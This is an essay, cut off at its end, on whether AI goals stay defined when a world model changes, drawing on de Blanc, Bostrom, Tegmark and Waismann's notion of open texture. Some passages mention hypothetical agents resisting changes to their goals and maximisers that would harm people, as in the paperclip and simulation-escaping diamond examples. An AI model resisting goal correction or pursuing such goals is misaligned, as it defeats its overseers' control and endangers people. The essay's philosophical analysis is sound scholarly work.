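# Open texture and the indeterminacy of goal concepts before any change of ontology

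## What is the argument that goals dissolve when a world model changes?

In the theory of AI risk, an agent is a system that chooses its actions to bring something about. It pursues a final goal for its own sake and subgoals only as means. The standard example of a final goal, chosen to be trivial, is to make as many paperclips as possible. The worry is that a very capable machine might use up everything people need to make them. This assumes that the machine keeps its goal while it learns far more about the world than its makers knew. Some critics reject that assumption because they think a goal has content only within some picture of the world, so an agent that replaces the picture may lose the goal or end up with a different one under the same name. One reply to them draws on the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who held that ordinary concepts leave some cases undecided from the start,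 a feature he called open texture.

### Goals and the models they depend on

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of its surroundings. The model's ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and states that it contains. The agent's goal concepts are the concepts, such as "paperclip" or "human", that express what the agent is trying to achieve.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early statement of the problem. De Blanc represents the agent's goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. The function is written U: O₀ → ℝ, where O₀ is the set of states in the agent's original ontology. In an ontological shift, the agent concludes that a different ontology, O₁, is more accurate and adopts it. Its predictions now concern states in O₁, for which U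 has no values, so the agent cannot rank its options until something links the two ontologies. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and tries to resolve it with a formal method of translation.

De Blanc gives the example of an agent taught classical physics, whose goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may contain no reference to them.

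A second example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website devoted to AI alignment. Its agent has the goal of making diamond, which seems about as precise as a goal can be. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. In the agent's model, each carbon atom is a basic token with a list of the tokens it is bound to, and the utility function counts tokens with the right list. Then the agent discovers nuclear physics, and its best model no longer contains carbon tokens. The commonsense response would be to conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and to count those. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and describes it as an open problem, with no candidate formula. Preventing the agent from changing its model wouldn't solve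 the problem either. An agent that can only consider universes of classical atoms would explain the evidence for quantum physics by supposing that it lives in a simulation, run on a giant computer made of classical atoms. It would then try to make diamond outside the simulation.

### The orthogonality thesis

The critics mainly target the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that an agent could "in principle" have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and does not imply wisdom or good sense. Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay and another whose only goal is to calculate more decimal places of pi.

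The words "more or less" leave room for exceptions. Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system might have no room for complicated motives, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The words "in principle" limit the thesis to logical possibility, so it does not imply that anyone would find it easy to give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choosing.

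Possibility alone would not make the paperclip machine frightening, because the goal also has to last. For that Bostrom has a separate argument, under the name of goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to stop anyone, itself included, from altering it. Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goal on purpose:

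- it wants to make an impression on others who can inspect its goals;
- others have preferences about what its goals should be;
- it has a goal about its own goals;
- part of the goal costs more to store than it is worth.

None of these cases involves an agent that intends to keep its goal but finds that the goal's terms no longer fit its model.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form is that there is "no extra difficulty or complication" in such an agent beyond the difficulty of the goal. In the supporting thought experiment, aliens offer people a million dollars for each paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to reason at least as well.

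The strong form is vulnerable to the critics' argument, and Arbital specifies how. The strong form allows a paperclip goal to add difficulty only in the search for actions that produce paperclips. It would count against the thesis if an agent had special difficulty making sure that it kept pursuing paperclips, while a benevolent agent had no such difficulty with its own goal. A single agent whose goals shift as it gets smarter would not count against the thesis, which is about the whole space of designs, since some designs may well behave that way.

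### The dissolution thesis

The critics' argument has no settled name. "Dissolution thesis" is a label adopted here; it echoes a phrase in *The Collapse of Fixed Goals* (2025), a blog post according to which harmful objectives "dissolve under reinterpretation". Put as briefly as possible, the argument runs:

1. An agent's goal is stated in the terms of the ontology it has at the time.
2. An agent that becomes very intelligent will replace that ontology, perhaps many times, with others that it takes to be more accurate.
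3. The old goal concepts need not match anything in the new ontology, and the goal contains no rule for carrying them across.
4. So after the shift the goal has no determinate content until something other than the goal supplies it.
5. What the agent then pursues depends on that further thing, and may differ from what it pursued before.
6. So a fixed arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, cannot be relied on in a very intelligent agent.

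Hardly anyone disputes that goals are stated in some ontology or that learning can overturn one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allows that a developing AI might go through ontological crises, but hopes that its conduct could still follow an essentially unchanging final value that it comes to understand better. De Blanc accepts that a goal can lose its content when the ontology changes, but treats this as an engineering problem to be fixed before the agent can plan. Unlike Bostrom and De Blanc, the critics also conclude that arbitrary goals will tend not to survive such changes.

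Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* gives a short version of the argument. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and a utility function is most naturally written relative to an ontology, so intelligence and utility function will be correlated through ontology. This contradicts the strong form of orthogonality. Taylor adds that paperclips matter most at roughly the human level of intelligence and become less natural to care about above it, and that forcing the old values onto the new ontology seems to take unnatural "warps". Taylor promises to drop the argument if someone finds a satisfactory way to carry a utility function from one ontology to another, but doubts that anyone will.

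### Undefined, reinterpreted or drifting

Defenders of the thesis differ on what happens to a goal when its ontology is replaced. The most drastic answer is that the goal may turn out to be undefined. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a self-improving AI has reason both to improve its model of the world and to keep its goals, and that these can conflict. A better model can bring a different understanding of reality, in which the old goals prove "misguided, meaningless or even undefined".

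Tegmark, a physicist, illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it does sensible things, such as making people more compassionate and getting them to church more often. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of human beings and their consciousness, and discovers that souls do not exist. Tegmark leaves open what the AI should do next. On this view, the same could happen to any goal that people give a machine based on their current understanding, such as "maximize the meaningfulness of human life".

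Tegmark also worries that a machine which understands how it got its goal may stop caring about it, much as people use contraceptives to thwart the reproductive "goal" of their genes. That worry would arise even if the goal had definite content, so it is not part of the dissolution thesis.

A less drastic possibility is that the agent reinterprets its goal. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues against what he calls the finality argument, which holds that a rational agent never changes its final goal because the change would not serve that goal. He objects that the agent's beliefs and goal are not separate to begin with. An agent understands its goal in terms of its understanding of the world, so if it learns from experience, the goal's meaning will probably change as it learns. Totschnig compares such a machine to people today who receive a commission phrased in terms of aether,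 phlogiston or vital force. They could take the words as the writers meant them, in which case nobody can carry out the commission. Or they could take the words as the writers would have meant them had they known modern science, and then they must guess what other people would have wanted.

Totschnig concedes that the goal might keep its name as the world model changes, so that an AI might still describe itself as "maximizing paperclips." He thinks the name gives the AI's makers no control, because they cannot foresee what it will come to cover. He also concedes that any estimate of how far the meaning would shift is speculative, so he adds a second argument, which he considers stronger. A machine with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal needs some value or principle behind it, and would adopt only goals it found valid. Because this argument is about justification,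 it could succeed even if every goal concept kept its meaning.

*Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation*, a post of 16 December 2025, also argues that an agent must reinterpret its goals when its world model changes. An agent evaluates its model's predictions rather than the world itself, and the model embodies choices about what counts as an object and which distinctions matter. The post's example is the goal of curing cancer, as someone might have set it in 1950. By the post's account, people then treated cancer as one disease, but later research divided it into hundreds of distinct genetic and cellular failures, so "curing" it no longer had a single meaning. Better prediction does not resolve this, because an agent could know exactly what will happen and still have no answer to what counts as success.

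*Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation* (McFadzean, 2025, with the language model ChatGPT 5.2 listed as co-author) gives the technical version of the argument. It distinguishes a goal expression, which is a finite string of symbols, from a utility function, which assigns values to outcomes. An interpretation I assigns a value, I(G, W, S), based on the goal expression G, the agent's model of the world W and its model of itself S. Two world models can predict equally well but divide the world up differently, and the same G can receive different values under each. So an agent's predictions might stabilize over time while the interpretation of its goal never does.

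McFadzean derives from this a theorem that no combination of intelligence, predictive accuracy, reflection and learning is enough to *guarantee* a fixed final goal. An agent could still have one, given extra structure such as a privileged ontology or an outside anchor for the meaning of its terms. The blog post is worded more strongly, as a claim that goals cannot be stable at all. The difference matters considerably for the dissolution thesis, because a designer who supplied the extra structure would have a machine with a fixed goal without contradicting the theorem.

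In a third account, the agent's values themselves change. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (Gillis, 2016) observes that most people carry on after upheavals in their worldview, though a few collapse or join a cult. Gillis explains this by arguing that a human being has no single utility function. A person has somewhat different priorities when fetching coffee in the morning and when walking around campus in the evening. These versions of the person work separately on a disturbing discovery and then merge, and in the process some values are lost and others spread. Gillis concludes that any mind that can do science will be "unfixed and mobile in value-space", meaning that its values drift. This conclusion depends on the assumption that only an architecture like this can survive ontological crises. On this account, a machine with a rigid goal could not carry out the radical inquiry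 needed to model human beings or exploit an unexpected discovery. It would fail, because people would probably anticipate the threat and destroy it.

*The Collapse of Fixed Goals*, published three days before the Conditionalism post on the same site, does not distinguish goal drift from reinterpretation. It presents goal drift as the way an agent stays coherent while its understanding deepens. It also denies that the agent may reinterpret its goals however it likes, because deciding that "paperclips" means anything one finds interesting would be self-deception and would damage the agent's picture of the world. It accepts orthogonality as a claim about abstract possibility, but holds that it fails for minds that reflect.

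### Goals that might be exempt

Tegmark claims that the only goals people can currently program that are guaranteed to stay well defined as the machine gets smarter are those expressed in physical quantities alone, such as particle arrangements, energy and entropy. A goal in chess is well defined because the game is bounded, but a goal for the whole future of the universe has no such limits. Strictly speaking, it would have to specify where every particle should be at the end of time, if time has an end. Tegmark lists some quantities that look definable in terms of particles, including the share of all matter that takes the form of a given organism, such as people or *E. coli*, and the computing capacity of the universe.

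Tegmark sees no reason to think that any definable goal would also be desirable. People are not the optimal solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so a machine with a rigorous goal could probably do better by getting rid of them. In his version of the argument, some fixed and arbitrary goals do survive a change of world model and are dangerous.

Totschnig rejects the exemption. The philosopher Steve Petersen suggested in 2017 that a paperclip goal might stay fixed if its designers wrote it in technical terms, as objects of a certain alloy, shape and size within set tolerances. Totschnig answers that technical terms depend on other terms, and that the whole network depends on scientific theories. The definition of the metre, for example, uses "light", "vacuum" and "second". If the theories behind such words proved wrong or confused, the agent would have to reinterpret the goal or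 give it up as meaningless. He makes the same point about Tegmark's particles, arguing that there is no unambiguous way to pick out particles, positions and moments in time. McFadzean makes the same argument about physical states, which an agent still has to represent through some model. The only exceptions McFadzean allows are goals such as producing one exact pattern of bits, which are stable but trivial.

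The authors draw different conclusions about the danger from AI. Totschnig thinks that both the fear of a paperclip AI and the hope of a superhuman AI under human control are unfounded. Gillis rules out paperclip maximisers but not "huge classes of dangerous AI". *The Collapse of Fixed Goals* is the most optimistic, arguing that a reflective machine cannot stably want anything harmful.

They also disagree, mostly without saying so, about whether goals are well defined before the ontology changes. Tegmark's soul-counting AI seems to start with a definite task and lose it on learning that souls do not exist. De Blanc writes that a goal may not be well defined with respect to the *new* ontology. But Totschnig holds that a goal is never completely well defined, and in the Conditionalism post, the problem with "cure cancer" is that the goal did not uniquely determine its own meaning across later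 discoveries. That would have been as true in 1950 as afterwards. Suppose someone promised that year to cure cancer and then cured half of the diseases now called cancer. They might have kept the promise in part or not at all, or there might be no answer. A question with no answer in this sense is indeterminate, which differs from having an unknown answer, because no fact settles it, including how people have used the concept. Were the goals in these examples determinate before the shift?

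## What did Waismann mean by open texture?

In *Verifiability*, a 1945 paper, Waismann argued that most empirical concepts, meaning those that people apply on the basis of experience, leave some possible cases undecided however carefully anyone defines them. If he was right, the concepts in which people state an agent's goals probably leave some cases undecided too. Waismann was writing about a theory of meaning that he had helped to found and now wanted to limit, not about agents or their goals.

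### The cat and the gold

Waismann had belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group that met around the philosopher Moritz Schlick in the 1920s and wanted philosophy to meet the standards of science. Its best-known doctrine was the verification principle, and the encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle* credits Waismann with the first explicit formulation, in a 1930 paper on probability. Schlick wrote that "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." On this view, a sentence has no meaning if no observation could count for or against it, and anyone who knows what a sentence means knows which observations would establish it. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) explains that in 1945 Waismann was arguing against the attempt to translate statements about material objects into statements about sense experience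 with no loss of meaning.

Waismann imagined checking the sentence "There is a cat next door" by going into the next room and seeing a cat. He could also pat it and make it purr. But the creature might later grow to a gigantic size, or come back from the dead in conditions where normal cats could not. Waismann thought that nothing in the way people use "cat" settles whether it would then be a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. A list of observations that captured the sentence's whole meaning would have to settle this, so no such list exists.

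His other main example is gold, a concept that looks exact. One might define gold by the characteristic lines of its spectrum, but Waismann asks what people should say about a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, but emitted a new sort of radiation. He expects the objection that such things do not happen, and replies that his argument only requires that they might. People define gold only far enough to tell it from other metals. "We introduce a concept and limit it in some directions", he writes in a passage that Shapiro and Roberts (2019) quote in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, and he adds that there are always other directions in which nobody has defined it. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, but by Waismann's argument that only adds one more limit. Many philosophers would disagree about gold in particular, because they think science can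 discover the exact boundaries of natural kinds.

Waismann called this feature *Porosität der Begriffe* in German, meaning the porosity of concepts. William Kneale, who spoke at the same symposium, suggested "open texture" as the English term, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later applied it to legal rules. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, regrets that the translation leaves out the word "concepts", because this omission has encouraged people to find open texture in things other than concepts.

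The idea came largely from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Section 80 of his *Philosophical Investigations* describes a chair that disappears when someone goes to fetch it, comes back, and then seems to disappear again. Waismann has a similar example, in which a friend across the room vanishes as he goes to shake the friend's hand and reappears seconds later. The *Investigations* came out only in 1953, but Ben-Yami (2025) points out in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* that Waismann had seen drafts and had heard Wittgenstein present related ideas. Wittgenstein also used the chair to argue that, although people have no rules for saying whether such a thing is a chair, it would be absurd to conclude that they attach no meaning to the word.

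### Why concepts have gaps

Waismann thinks the gaps exist because nobody can finish describing a real object. He could describe the size, shape and colour of his right hand, then its tissue and the chemistry of its bones, and there would always be something to add. Ogleznev breaks the argument into two steps: verification is incomplete because the definitions of the terms are incomplete, and the definitions are incomplete because empirical descriptions are.

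The step from descriptions to definitions is weak because a new detail about an object may have no bearing on whether a concept applies to it. Definitions of "cat" do not mention collars, yet a cat wearing a collar is plainly a cat. Ben-Yami complains that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries. The collar example shows why that would be a mistake, since ordinary usage settles many cases that no definition covers. Imocrante and Zanetti (2020), in *Why Open Texture?*, object that the argument is circular if descriptions are incomplete because their own words have open texture.

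Shapiro and Roberts have a more modest explanation that suits the examples better. People who use the word "cat" take for granted that cats do not suddenly become gigantic or return from the dead. Because these assumptions hold, nobody has needed a rule for what to say if they fail. People notice the gap when an assumption fails or when someone imagines it failing. This explanation gives a reason to expect gaps wherever the use of a word depends on regularities that might not hold. It doesn't prove that every empirical concept has gaps, and Shapiro and Roberts don't claim that every case of open texture works this way.

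### A definition without verification

Shapiro and Roberts also give a definition that makes no mention of observation or certainty. It concerns predicates, which are words such as "cat" or "bald" that apply to some things and not to others. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine that P applies to *a*, and neither determine that it does not. Established use here includes any attempt to fix the meaning by decree. In symbols, with D for "use and the facts together determine that" and ◇ for "it is possible that", P has open texture if

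◇∃a (¬D P(a) ∧ ¬D ¬P(a)).

An object that fits the formula is a borderline case of P. The formula includes the clause about non-linguistic facts because use alone seldom settles whether a word applies to an object. Whether a given ring is gold, for example, depends on what the ring is made of as well as on how people use "gold". A case is undecided only if all the facts about the object and the use of the word together still give no answer.

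Other definitions differ in strength. Kendrick (2023), in *The Dynamics of Open Texture*, leaves out the ◇ and requires that an undecided object actually exists. By that standard, a gigantic cat that nobody will ever meet does not give "cat" its open texture. Simon Blackburn's *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy*, which Shapiro and Roberts quote, instead holds that undecided possibilities remain "however tightly we think we define an expression". This is closest to what Waismann believed. It means that the formula is true of P and of every sharpening of P. A sharpening is a way of deciding the undecided cases without changing those already settled. This claim is much harder to establish, because one example of an undecided cat shows only that the present concept has a gap.

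### Vagueness, ambiguity and ignorance

Waismann distinguishes open texture from vagueness, for which his examples are "heap" and "pink". Vague words lack a sharp boundary along a familiar scale. Pink shades gradually into red, and anyone who knows the word knows roughly where the doubtful shades lie. "Cat" has open texture because learning the word does not prepare anyone for an animal that comes back from the dead. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, admits that the definition above may not capture this difference, since on some views of vagueness a man with thinning hair also fits it. He relies instead on the remark that cases of open texture "typically come out of the blue".

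Ambiguity is easier to separate. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, separates it using invented words for numbers. A number is nice₁ if it is greater than 15 and not nice₁ if it is less than 13, and these rules leave 13, 14 and 15 undecided. The word nice₂ has two definitions, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14", which conflict for 15. The ambiguous word, nice₂, has too much meaning, while nice₁ has too little. An undecided case of "cat" is like the number 14 under the rules for nice₁.

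Fine's nice₃ means exactly "greater than 15", so its meaning is complete. People may still be unable to answer some questions about it, such as whether there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by two) among the nice₃ numbers, but that would be due to ignorance rather than a gap in the meaning. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday version of the contrast. People may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, and his mother can try to settle it by calculating his body mass. But if someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, no calculation would settle whether this counts as decapitation.

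The philosopher J. L. Austin, writing at about the same time as Waismann, described how the two situations differ for a speaker. Suppose someone has made sure that a bird is a real goldfinch, and it then explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. Austin thinks that people would not say they had been wrong to call it a goldfinch. In his words, "we don't know what to say". But if the cat next door turned out to be a toy, everyone would know to say that they had made a mistake.

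Waismann himself conflates the two. He asks whether he can be "absolutely certain" that there is a cat next door, which is a question about knowledge, but his argument requires that in some cases there is nothing to know. Ben-Yami counts this among Waismann's faults and recommends following Wittgenstein instead. Shapiro and Roberts advise readers not to rely too heavily on Waismann's talk of verification, and their definition avoids the problem. A more radical doubt remains, because some philosophers hold that vagueness is itself a form of ignorance and that even "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. If the same were true of "cat", the gigantic creature would either be a cat or not, whatever anyone could say about it.

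### Do stricter rules help?

Waismann claims that "vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot". He is more or less right about vagueness. Shapiro and Roberts suggest a rule that a man is tall if and only if his height is at least 1.835 metres. This settles nearly all the doubtful cases. A little doubt remains because people are slightly taller in the morning than in the evening, but another rule could specify when to measure them.

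Imocrante and Zanetti do the same with "bald". Suppose people adopted a rule that decided every borderline case they knew of, perhaps by counting hairs. They might still meet a person with two heads, one hairy and one hairless. No rule about the number of hairs on a head decides whether this person is bald, so the example, which comes from the philosopher Fenner Tanswell, supports Waismann.

Yet once someone has thought of the two-headed person, a new rule can decide that case too. Shapiro and Roberts say that unexpected cases are easy to deal with when they turn up. Speakers can decide them one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms. Stricter rules can therefore close any gap that people have noticed, but it is difficult to close all the gaps in advance because, as Shapiro and Roberts put it, "we do not know where the indeterminacy comes from". By contrast,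 the only possible undecided cases for nice₁ are 13, 14 and 15, and one more line in the definition would decide them.

One might try to do the same for "cat" with a blanket rule that nothing is a cat if it has a property no cat has had before. This excludes the gigantic cat and the cat that comes back to life, but it would also have excluded the first cat to wear a collar, which was obviously still a cat, so the rule is not a sharpening. Limiting the rule to *important* new properties would leave cases where importance is undecided. These failures don't prove that no blanket rule could work, but they suggest that a rule general enough to cover the unforeseen will either get clear cases wrong or depend on another word that has gaps. Waismann's contrast between vagueness and open texture is therefore best taken as a point about foresight. People can see in advance where along a scale they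 will need a rule, but they cannot list every respect in which a new case might be unusual.

Waismann also describes open texture as "something like possibility of vagueness". Ogleznev defends the phrase by comparing it with the possibility of error, which is not a type of error. Ben-Yami thinks the phrase misdescribes open texture, and also objects that Waismann treats vagueness as a fluctuating use of a word. The complaint has some merit. If gigantic cats appeared tomorrow, everyone might immediately agree to call them cats. The use of the word would then never fluctuate, even though its earlier use had not required people to apply it to them.

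### Cases that never arise

Whether a concept has a gap before anyone encounters it matters a good deal for goals, because the agents in the critics' examples meet the troublesome cases only after they change their model of the world. Fine calls a predicate *extensionally* vague if it has borderline cases and *intensionally* vague if it could have them. (He uses "vague" for any deficiency of meaning, which is broader than Waismann's use.) His example is "bald", which he presumes has borderline cases. If all men were either hairy or hairless, it would have none, and every statement that a particular man was bald would be true or false. But the word would still be intensionally vague, because a man with thinning hair could exist and the rules would not decide whether he was bald.

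Fine says that this is "roughly" Waismann's distinction between vagueness and open texture, "but without the epistemological overtones". The match is only rough because Fine's version leaves out the element of surprise. In the world of hairy and hairless men, the missing cases lie along a familiar scale, so Waismann might well call "bald" vague there too. Standard definitions of vagueness also often refer to possible cases. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, calls "bald" vague because "there can be situations" in which it is indeterminate whether the word applies. A case from an unexpected direction may also be actual, as when medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the child, and people had to ask which was the mother.

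A concept can be indeterminate before anyone meets or raises a case it leaves undecided, and this kind of indeterminacy is *latent*. Suppose that a man with thinning hair does turn up in Fine's world, and nothing people have ever said or done with the word "bald" decides whether it applies to him. His arrival did not change how they had used the word before, so their past use did not decide his case the day before he came either. Similarly, in a community that happens to use only numbers below 10 and above 20, nobody will ever ask whether 14 is nice₁, but anyone who read the rules could see that they do not cover it.

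A word can leave possible cases undecided even if it always gives an answer when people need one, just as a contract can fail to cover floods even in dry years, when nobody has reason to regret the omission. Shapiro and Roberts have some sympathy with the view that such a word has no defect, since they think it not particularly helpful to decide every possible case in advance. But that view concerns whether the gap does any harm rather than whether it exists.

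A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as possible. Suppose the laws of nature rule out gold that emits a new sort of radiation. Waismann's example is then not evidence of a gap if we count only physically possible cases. But if we count every case that can be described without contradiction, nearly every concept has gaps, most of them too remote to matter to any agent. Counting only what is possible in the agent's own model would be no better. De Blanc's temperature-controlling agent started with a classical model in which the atoms of quantum physics were not possible, although they had surrounded the agent all along. Anyone looking for latent indeterminacy in an agent's goal therefore has to consider what might really be the case, including things that the agent's first ontology could not represent.

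### Are any concepts closed?

Waismann thought that mathematical concepts have no open texture. Giving the three sides of a triangle describes it completely, because any further detail either follows from the description or contradicts it. By contrast, one can always add to the description of a real hand. He treated open texture as separate from the question of what people can verify. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody can check all the even numbers one by one, but this does not give the concept of a natural number an open texture.

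Shapiro doubts that all mathematical concepts are closed. He asks what to say about three-sided figures in a space of varying curvature, where it is unclear what counts as a straight line. "Euclidean triangle" seems to him a safer example of a closed concept than "triangle". He argues that other mathematical notions, including "polyhedron" and "computable", had open texture until mathematicians gave them rigorous definitions, which at least appear to have removed it. If so, mathematicians close particular concepts by defining them.

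In *Open texture clarified*, Vecht (2020) calls a concept open-textured if it is not fully defined with regard to unexpected questions. Vecht argues that this is equivalent to two other conditions. The first is that the class of analytic sentences containing the concept can change, where analytic sentences are those true in virtue of meaning alone, such as "a vixen is a female fox". The second is that the concept's definition is not algebraic. The usual model of an algebraic definition is that of a group in mathematics, which is a set with an operation that obeys a short list of axioms. Anything that satisfies the axioms is a group, so an unexpected object raises no further question about whether it is one. Vecht concludes that every concept has open texture except the algebraically defined concepts of mathematics. This claim is stronger than Waismann's, since he exempted some empirical concepts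 and all mathematical ones. It would cover any goal that concerns the physical world, but it doesn't show how many undecided cases a goal has or how likely an agent is to meet them.

Waismann doubted that there is always an answer to whether a concept is still the same after the analytic sentences about it change. In a later series of papers, "Analytic–Synthetic", he considers whether the word "time" changed its meaning when people found out how to measure time. He says that no precise rules govern the word, so asking whether its meaning has changed is operating "with too blurred an expression". This counts against any simple test that relies on whether a goal's words still mean the same to decide whether the goal has survived a change of ontology.

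Even a goal stated in purely mathematical terms can have open texture. Bostrom's example of a machine that calculates decimal places of pi seems the least likely to have it, because mathematics fixes every digit. But calculating happens in the physical world, and the definition of pi does not settle whether the machine has calculated a digit if it writes that digit in a form that nothing could ever read.

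## Do "paperclip" and "human" already have undecided cases?

People learn the concept of a paperclip from ordinary office life. Suppose an agent's ontology contains only what an office worker knows about, such as wire, plastic, paper, and the shapes, sizes and uses of things. The agent has no concept of atoms and never revises its ontology. If some objects in that ontology are neither clearly paperclips nor clearly something else, the goal of making paperclips has borderline cases without any ontological shift.

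### Paperclips in an ordinary office

A paperclip is, roughly, a piece of bent wire made to hold sheets of paper together. An ordinary one has the right material, shape, origin and function, so nobody needs to decide which of these matters most.

A plastic clip is not made of wire, but shops and office workers readily call it a paperclip. Ordinary usage settles this case, and the rough definition was too narrow. A binder clip, a folded strip of spring steel with two handles, is harder to classify. It holds paper together, often better than a paperclip does, but it looks quite different and has its own name.

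A paperclip may snap into two halves that can't hold paper. People often keep calling a thing by its old name after it stops working, as they do with a broken clock, but nobody would call a spoonful of metal filings a paperclip because it used to be one. A clip that is slowly straightened starts as a paperclip and ends as a piece of wire, and no particular angle seems to mark the change.

If perfectly shaped paperclips were made smaller and smaller, they would eventually be too small to fit over the edge of a sheet. Whether those still count as paperclips would matter a lot to an agent that wanted as many as possible, because halving every dimension of a clip yields eight for the metal of one. If a storm bent a piece of fence wire into the right shape, the wire could hold paper well, but nobody would have made it into a clip. Most people would probably call it a paperclip if someone used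 it, but if nobody ever found it, ordinary usage gives little guidance.

A picture of a paperclip is clearly not a paperclip. A clip in a simulated office is a less clear case, because it bends, slips and holds simulated sheets together, and simulated clerks would call it a paperclip. Arbital describes a diamond-making agent that concludes its own world is a simulation and tries to make diamond outside it. In effect, the agent decides that simulated diamond does not count as diamond.

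A goal can be indeterminate even if its concept has no undecided cases. If everyone agreed on exactly which objects are paperclips, the instruction to make as many as possible would still leave open whether to maximise the number that exist at one moment or the number ever made. It would also leave open whether a wire that someone bends into a paperclip, straightens and bends back counts once or twice.

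Designers could answer many of these questions in advance. Petersen's suggestion of a fixed alloy, shape and size would rule out the tiny clips. But it would also rule out plastic clips, which people already count as paperclips, so it would replace the concept instead of making it more precise. A utility function like de Blanc's would settle every case within the old ontology, since it assigns a number to every state in the model, including states full of tiny clips. But the meaning of "paperclip" would not determine the number for those states, so whoever wrote the function would have had to choose it.

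### Embryos, ancestors and copied minds

Goals meant to protect people depend on the concept expressed by the noun "human", not the adjective, since a human hair is human without being *a* human.

An embryo has human parents and human genes from the start. But it cannot yet think or feel, and for roughly the first two weeks it can still split into twins, so an agent counting humans might not know how many to count. Many people believe, on biological, religious or moral grounds, that there is a definite answer to whether an embryo is a human being, but they disagree about which answer is correct. This makes the embryo a risky example of indeterminacy, because one side may be right.

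A brain-dead patient has permanently lost all brain function while a ventilator keeps the heart beating and the body warm. The body is clearly human, but an agent with the goal of keeping humans alive would need to know whether the patient still counts as a living human. Before ventilators, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function normally stopped within minutes of each other, so people had little reason to say which of them mattered. This fits Shapiro and Roberts's explanation that concepts have gaps where their use assumes some regularity. Many countries now treat such patients as legally dead.

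Everyone has distant ape-like ancestors that nobody would call human, yet no generation differed enough from its parents to count as the first humans. Neanderthals are another undecided case. They had a distinctive build and often count as a separate species, but they also had children with the ancestors of many people alive today.

A chimera is an animal with cells from more than one source, and biologists have grown early monkey embryos that contain human cells. A pig with a human pancreas would presumably still be a pig, but it is less obvious whether a pig with a largely human brain would be.

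A computer copy of a human mind, which nobody has yet made, would reproduce the workings of someone's brain so closely that it had that person's memories and way of talking. It would have a human psychology but no human biology, and people have only ever used the word "human" for things that had both.

### Three sources of doubt

Some of these cases are doubtful because a property comes in degrees, others because criteria that normally go together conflict, and others because nobody had the situation in mind when the concept took shape. Égré (2026) describes all three sources of doubt in the encyclopedia article *Vagueness*. His example of degree is "tall", which can be read as "having a height greater than *t*", with the value of *t* left open. His example of conflicting criteria is "intelligent", where people have to choose which qualities matter and how to weigh them.

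Égré explains open texture with a program that learns to sort pictures of plants from labelled examples. For each new picture, it gives every kind of plant a probability. If two kinds get nearly equal probabilities, the picture lies close to a boundary. If even the highest probability is very low, the plant does not seem to belong to any kind the program has learned, and a simulated paperclip is more like this second case.

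The table sorts the cases by the main source of doubt and by what someone would need to know in order to raise them.

| Case | Main source of doubt | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clip slowly straightened | Degree | Everyday life |
| Clip snapped in half | Conflict between origin and function | Everyday life |
| Clip too small for paper | Conflict between shape and function, with degrees of smallness | Everyday life |
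| Wire bent by chance | Conflict between function and origin | Everyday life |
| Clip in a simulation | Unforeseen | Computers |
| Embryo | Degree, and conflict between descent and abilities | How pregnancy begins and develops |
| Brain-dead patient | Conflict between heartbeat and brain function | Life support |
| Hominin ancestor | Degree | Evolution |
| Human-animal chimera | Unforeseen | Cell biology |
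| Copied mind | Unforeseen | A technology that can be imagined but does not exist |

An agent could meet four of the paperclip cases on its first day in the office, without knowing any science. To consider the simulated clip and the copied mind, it would need some idea of what computers might do, but no new account of what wire or people are made of.

The hominin ancestor is weaker support for the reply to the critics. Someone who believed that each species began separately would not have expected any intermediate ancestors, and the theory of evolution changed what people took a species to be, which a critic could fairly call an ontological shift. Doubts about unforeseen cases also tend to become doubts of the other two kinds once people examine the cases. Once someone describes a chimera, the remaining questions are mostly about how many human cells it has and which organs matter.

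### How people classify everyday things

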